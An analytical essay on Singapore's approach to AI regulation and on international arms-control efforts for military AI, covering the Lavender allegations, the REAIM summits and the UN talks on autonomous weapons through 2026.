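Employers in Singapore find AI skills the hardest to hire for. The government plans to train 100,000 workers to be "bilingual in AI", meaning able to apply AI in their own occupation. But Harjani thinks policy here is difficult while companies are still experimenting and schools are still adjusting. Land, energy and water are also scarce, and the government halted construction of new data centres from 2019 to 2022. The local industry is small. Singapore produced no AI "unicorns" (start-ups worth at least a billion dollars)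 between 2023 and 2025, despite state support that included direct investment.

The last part of the chapter is about social and geopolitical risks, for which success is harder to measure. AI has made convincing fakes easy to produce, and in February 2026 a disinformation campaign on YouTube used it to target Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. Harjani notes that Singapore had not followed Australia in banning under-16s from social media, and doubts that such measures would be an easy solution. Neutrality between the United States and China now "seems quaint" to him, given how deeply every country depends on others for AI. He concludes that flexibility will be crucial and that a third national AI strategy may have different aims.

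In 2021 Harjani asked how Singapore could keep AI from harming people and losing their trust. In 2026 he asks mainly whether Singapore can stay competitive. Because this is a different question, his later argument is mostly not a retreat from the earlier one. A shortage of engineers or electricity is no reason for or against a liability law. The need for flexibility doesn't settle whether Singapore should legislate either, since a flexible government can pass laws when it needs to.

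He does seem to have softened on one point. In 2021 he and Auyong presented regulation as a way to compete, because trusted products would sell abroad. In 2026 he credits the light-touch model with supporting competitiveness, and he no longer gives an economic reason for a law. He also does not mention the concerns about liability and classification. They may have mattered more to Auyong, or Harjani may have had no room for them in a five-page chapter.

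The limits he describes bear on legislation in a way he does not explore. Lim argues that a small, open economy's laws alone cannot change how the most advanced AI models are built. Singapore can regulate the bank or hospital that uses a model, but it has little power over the foreign company that trains it.

### What Singapore has legislated since 2021

Parliament has passed no general AI law, but it has passed several narrow ones that apply to AI. Chambers lists four since 2021:

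| Law | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act 2024 | Bans realistic fakes of candidates in online election advertising |
| Workplace Fairness Act 2025 | Protects workers from discrimination on grounds such as age, race and disability |
| Criminal Law (Miscellaneous Amendments) Act 2025 | Makes it easier to prosecute people who use AI to create wholly synthetic images of a person, or child abuse material |
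| Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025 | Creates a tort of "inauthentic material abuse", which includes AI-generated material |

The workplace law does not single out AI, but the manpower minister told Parliament in 2024 that employers must follow fair employment guidelines whatever technology they use. Some older laws also apply to AI in particular sectors. For example, medical devices that use machine learning must be registered, and trials of self-driving vehicles have had special rules since 2017.

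Lim sees a pattern in which Singapore relies on existing law until it fails to cover a specific harm, and then legislates quickly and narrowly. The election law, for example, took about five weeks. Lim adds that Singapore acts fastest on harms that citizens can easily see, such as scams and deepfakes. A biased hiring tool is harder to notice and closer to the sort of harm that worried Harjani and Auyong.

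The four laws only partly match the proposals in the 2021 RSIS commentary. The online safety law comes closest to the proposed liability rules, because it lets victims of faked material bring their own claims. None of the four classifies AI systems by risk. Harjani's 2026 chapter would have been stronger if he had discussed these laws, since two deal directly with the deepfakes he worries about.

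Scarce land and energy may prompt a law sooner than AI safety does. The government introduced a Digital Infrastructure Bill in Parliament on 8 September 2026, according to CNA's *Introduction of Government Bills* (2026). In May, it was planning to use the act to raise minimum sustainability standards for data centres.

### Moving closer to a general law

The government has not ruled out the broader law. Its May 2026 strategy update said it was "assessing the need for horizontal AI legislation" and would not hesitate to legislate where this was necessary and effective. It prefers to test its assumptions through voluntary frameworks first. Harjani and Auyong described much the same sequence in 2021, but they thought the time for the next step was near. Three months after the update, Lim still reported no immediate plans for a general law. The update is also not the third strategy Harjani had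 in mind. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, called it a "double-click" (*Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026*, 2026).

In a September post covered by AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026), Teo made an argument much like the one about food. She wrote that hundreds or thousands of standards and regulations let people board aircraft without worrying, and that civil aviation would never have grown without that assurance. "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI," she added. But the initiatives she cited, including AI Verify and the governance frameworks, are voluntary, and she said that safeguards for AI need more research and testing. Airlines must follow safety rules, so her comparison supports stricter regulation than her policy does.

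The following month the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). If it treats such uses more strictly, it will need some version of the risk classification that Harjani and Auyong proposed. Tan (2026) reported in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* that the ministry held that existing guidelines already apply to AI agents while it reviews the safeguards. The government was also running trials to learn how to use agents responsibly, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

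AI agents raise two concerns that Harjani had in different years. They can cause harm while working as intended, and attackers can use them. As of October, Singapore's government agencies had reported no cyberattack by an unsupervised agent. Lim considers attacks from abroad one of the hardest risks for Singapore's model to address, because there may be no company in Singapore to hold responsible. A general AI law would also be hard to enforce against a foreign attacker, though it could require companies in Singapore to defend their systems.

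It could do more about agents that local companies deploy. On 4 November Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told Parliament that Singapore was working with industry, regulators and other countries on safeguards and standards for such agents. AsiaOne's headline, *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026), is close to the liability question that Harjani and Auyong raised in 2021.

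## Arms control for military AI

In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an online publication run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, alleged that Israel's military was using an AI system called Lavender to identify people to attack in Gaza. The magazine, which relied on interviews with anonymous insiders, also reported that the people meant to check the system's suggestions often acted only as a "rubber stamp". The military replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether a person is one. The Guardian cast doubt on this denial, citing video of a 2023 conference where a military speaker described a tool much like Lavender.

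Harjani (2024) treated the allegations as unproven. In *Lavender's Impact*, a commentary that the Honolulu think tank Pacific Forum published on 13 June, he wrote that outsiders could not verify either side's claims. He called this a significant concern because armed forces keep finding new uses for AI. This difficulty matters even more for arms control than he suggests. Inspectors can count missiles, but if outsiders cannot establish whether a military uses a certain program, they cannot establish that it has stopped.

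### The argument of 2024

Harjani starts from the lack of any treaty regulating or prohibiting military AI. Without one, he considers states "effectively unrestrained" in using it, even if they have promised to use it responsibly. This is too strong, because international humanitarian law applies to an attack whatever software helped to plan it, and it requires commanders to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. But it has no rule specific to AI, for instance on how carefully a person must check a machine's suggestion before acting on it.

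The United Nations talks on LAWS are unlikely to produce that rule. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. In 2017 they set up a group of governmental experts, which agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019 but could not agree on whether a new treaty was necessary. Harjani points out that even a successful treaty on LAWS would not cover Lavender, which, if it worked as alleged, was an AI-based decision-support system because it only proposed targets.

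The expert group's later working definition supports his view, because it covers only systems that can both select and engage a target. Mei Ching Liu, Harjani's colleague in the MTP, noted in a December 2025 commentary for RSIS that this could include the automatic guns that protect some Vietnamese frigates from incoming missiles. A treaty using this definition might therefore regulate those guns but not software that only suggests which people to kill.

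The major powers could close this gap, but Harjani thinks they have no incentive to accept limits on themselves. The United States and China do not trust each other, and negotiations are slow. Governments in the Indo-Pacific also find it hard to separate military AI from their disputes over the South China Sea, Taiwan and North Korea. He did not expect the magazine's report to have any tangible effect on arms control.

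Another obstacle is that private companies lead the development of AI, whereas states led the development of nuclear weapons. Harjani finds it unclear how governments would limit the military use of civilian technology. Even the EU's AI Act exempts national security.

He recommends that Indo-Pacific states build up their capacity to govern military AI. He thinks the EU could help, particularly in South and Southeast Asia, where many governments had barely begun to think about the subject.

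This does not follow very closely from the diagnosis. If the decisions rest with the major powers, better-trained officials in Jakarta or Hanoi will not change them. Training could still help smaller states write rules for their own forces, ask suppliers harder questions and enter negotiations with their own positions. Harjani also calls it "quite meaningless" to develop verification and enforcement mechanisms without a binding agreement. These mechanisms may well have to come first, since states rarely accept limits if they cannot check that others are complying.

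### Liu on decision-support systems

Liu made a similar argument in a paper that RSIS published on 24 June 2024, 11 days after Harjani's. She explains how Lavender allegedly worked. The military trained it on information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad so that it learned their typical characteristics. It then combined intelligence such as intercepted chat messages and social media data to estimate how likely a person was to belong to either group. Another system, the Gospel, allegedly identified buildings that militants used.

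The phrase "killer robots" helped campaigners start the UN talks, but Liu thinks it now distorts the debate, because armies will probably use decision-support systems more widely than autonomous weapons. The two also raise different legal problems. When an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, it may be impossible to find a person to hold responsible. A decision-support system leaves the decision formally with a person, but that person may only be deferring to the machine. Liu wanted Singapore to raise the subject at international meetings and to train policymakers in the relevant law.

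She also reports the opposing view that such systems can help commanders obey the law, for example by estimating how much different means of attack would harm civilians. *AI for Military Decision Making*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, explains that commanders are interested because they have to combine a lot of information quickly to make life-and-death decisions. The same pressure makes it tempting to approve whatever the software proposes.

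Harjani had warned that concerns like those in Gaza would eventually reach the Indo-Pacific. They have at least spread beyond Gaza. In *The First AI War*, Pradhan (2026) describes an unprecedented use of AI and autonomous systems to find and strike targets in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in late February 2026.

### Progress on norms in 2024

Harjani reviewed a year of diplomacy in *Military AI Governance in 2024: One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, which RSIS published on 10 January 2025. The step forward was on norms, which are shared but not legally binding expectations about how states should behave.

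Two voluntary initiatives had produced most of these norms. The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits, which led to a "Call to Action" in The Hague in 2023 and a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024. At the first summit, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which other states could endorse.

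The UN expert group on LAWS, by contrast, could lead to a treaty, but it works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Its members disagreed about which weapons count as LAWS and whether to ban all of them or only those that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Austria, frustrated by the slow progress, took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which does not need consensus.

Harjani gives smaller states much of the credit for the progress on norms. More countries had endorsed the Blueprint than the American declaration. In November 2024 both the United States and China voted in the General Assembly's disarmament committee for a Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI. He thinks the success of REAIM nudged them to do so.

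The evidence for a nudge is weak because the resolution required little of anyone. Its main result was a report compiling the views of states and others. China had rejected the Blueprint two months earlier, mainly over wording about human involvement in nuclear weapons decisions, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. Yet that November Xi Jinping agreed with Joe Biden that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. This fits Harjani's view that China's refusal to sign did not amount to opposition, but it also suggests that China preferred to settle this question with the United States rather than at a summit led by smaller countries.

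Harjani praises these efforts but doubts that norms can constrain anyone. He writes that enforceable limits are hard to impose without legally binding agreements, and that the wars in Gaza and Ukraine had already shown an urgent need for arms control.

Participation was also limited. In Southeast Asia, only Brunei, the Philippines and Singapore had endorsed the Blueprint, and only Singapore had endorsed the US declaration. Harjani's three things to watch in 2025 were American policy under Donald Trump, whether the existing platforms would move beyond norms, and whether more countries would take part.

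He spoke on these themes in Kuala Lumpur that April. ISIS Malaysia published the questions for the session, including which international platforms could introduce a binding instrument, but apparently no record of what he said.

### The United States under Trump

Harjani thought the new administration might abandon the Political Declaration, and he doubted that it would take part in other international efforts. He was nearly right about the declaration. In his July 2026 paper for RSIS, he reports that all work on it paused when the administration changed. The Biden administration had held only one plenary meeting, which set up working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight. (Harjani dates the meeting to March 2024 in one paper and November 2024 in the other.)

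American support for REAIM ended too. Neither the United States nor China endorsed "Pathways to Action", the document from the third summit, which Spain hosted in A Coruña in February 2026.

| Summit | Document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | Nearly 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Yes | No |
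| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

The rivalry with China explains only part of the decline. Delegates said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The United States kept taking part in the UN talks on LAWS but argued there against a timetable for binding rules. It largely preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

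### From norms to rules

The 20 principles in REAIM's 2026 document are still only voluntary norms. They include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, robust testing, and training for operators. Dawn reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed on the day. Ten more signed later.

In *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (RSIS, 2026), Harjani and Liu compared the document with the advice of an expert commission linked to REAIM. The document contains only two of the commission's five core recommendations, and leaves out a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. The missing nuclear agreement did not surprise them, because in 2025 every nuclear-armed state had either voted against a General Assembly resolution on AI and nuclear weapons or abstained.

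The UN talks came closer to producing rules. Before the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, 50 states led by Ireland called for a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, with 25 days of meetings in 2027. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority at the conference backed a similar plan with a 2028 deadline.

Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that favours a treaty, describes in detail how the plan was weakened. By Thursday evening its main provisions were in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed on. During Friday night the majority gave up the word "protocol" for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning a weaker draft still called for states to negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to those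 words and to "negotiate", and both were gone by half past three.

On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not decide whether it will be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could look half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Campaigners saw the agreement as two more years of delay.

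Harjani correctly predicted that the consensus rule would keep hampering a binding agreement. States now have a deadline for producing a text, which is some progress, but Russia and the United States can each veto it. Because the text concerns autonomous weapons, it would probably still not cover a system like Lavender.

### Southeast Asia's part

In January 2025 Harjani wrote that ASEAN had yet to deal with military AI in substance, and mentioned a suggestion that its defence ministers take the lead. On 26 February the ministers issued a joint statement committing ASEAN members to promote responsible use of AI in defence, on the principle that accountability "can never be transferred to machines" (ASEAN 2025). They also recognised the need for safeguards, including human judgement and control over the use of force.

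Most of their practical commitments, though, are to share knowledge, training and technology so that weaker members can catch up. The statement is as much a plan for adopting military AI as for restraining it. That July, ASEAN's foreign ministers went a little further, expressing concern about the effects of autonomous weapons on security and stability.

Support for REAIM shrank in the region. The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists the Philippines and Singapore as endorsers, but not Brunei. Participation in the UN talks is also limited. Liu counted four Southeast Asian parties to the CCW: Cambodia, Laos, the Philippines and Singapore. In September 2025 Thailand, which is only an observer, joined a call for negotiations on LAWS. Singapore backed a more cautious statement that did not call for negotiations. The Philippines did not join the call, although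 it supports a binding instrument.

Discussion of arms control for military AI widened after Harjani's paper, but mostly through regional statements that commit the countries making them to little. Kenya will host the next REAIM summit in April 2027, which may bring more states from outside Europe into the discussion.

### The case for voluntary norms

Simon Cleobury, a former British disarmament diplomat, defends declarations in *Barriers to New Arms Control Regulation on AI* (RSIS, 2023), which he wrote in collaboration with the MTP. Harjani cites the paper in his commentary on Lavender. Cleobury argues that states can take years just to agree on where and how to negotiate a treaty, and that the treaty has little effect if the main military users of AI stay out. He argues that moving the talks to a forum without a consensus rule makes these users more likely to stay out.

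Declarations are much quicker and can build confidence for later negotiations. Nuclear-armed states have made similar promises before by declaring moratoria on nuclear tests. Cleobury proposed that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council each promise never to use AI in the command and control of their nuclear weapons, and that the Council endorse these promises in a resolution. He admits that such promises are hard to verify and easy to revoke.

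Supporters of norms also want to keep the benefits of military AI, as did participants at the MTP's 2024 conference. REAIM (2026) lists benefits such as less danger to soldiers, better protection of civilians and better-informed decisions. On this view, a broad ban could lead to more deaths.

Harjani's analysis offers another argument for norms, though he does not make it. REAIM covers all military uses of AI, while the talks that might lead to binding rules cover only autonomous weapons. Voluntary norms are the only AI-specific international rules that states have come close to agreeing on for decision-support systems like Lavender.

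The 2026 summit nevertheless weakened the case for norms. A voluntary text is attractive mainly because powerful states may accept it when they would refuse a treaty, but in A Coruña the two most powerful states refused to endorse one. The 45 endorsements still have some value, because the states that gave them include three with nuclear weapons (Britain, France and Pakistan) and Ukraine, which is using AI in a war.

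A binding agreement within Southeast Asia is another possibility. Ngô Di Lân, a researcher at the Diplomatic Academy of Vietnam, proposes one modelled on the region's nuclear-weapon-free zone. It would require a human veto over any lethal action, set up a hotline for incidents and suspend the riskiest deployments of LAWS for at least three to five years. This could reduce the danger of accidental clashes at sea, but outside powers would only be invited to respect it. A veto alone also would not have prevented what +972 Magazine alleged, because the people checking Lavender's suggestions could already reject them but reportedly seldom looked closely enough to do so.

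By July 2026 Harjani was trying to make the voluntary summits more useful. He wanted the Nairobi meeting to rely less on another joint document and to consider working groups on specific issues, a permanent forum for private companies and more training through regional consultations. These measures fall well short of the arms control he had called urgent 18 months earlier, but willing states could begin them without the United States, China or Russia. He thinks AI's effect on military decision-making is one subject that suits REAIM, and a working group on it could draft guidelines on how a person should check a target proposed by a machine.
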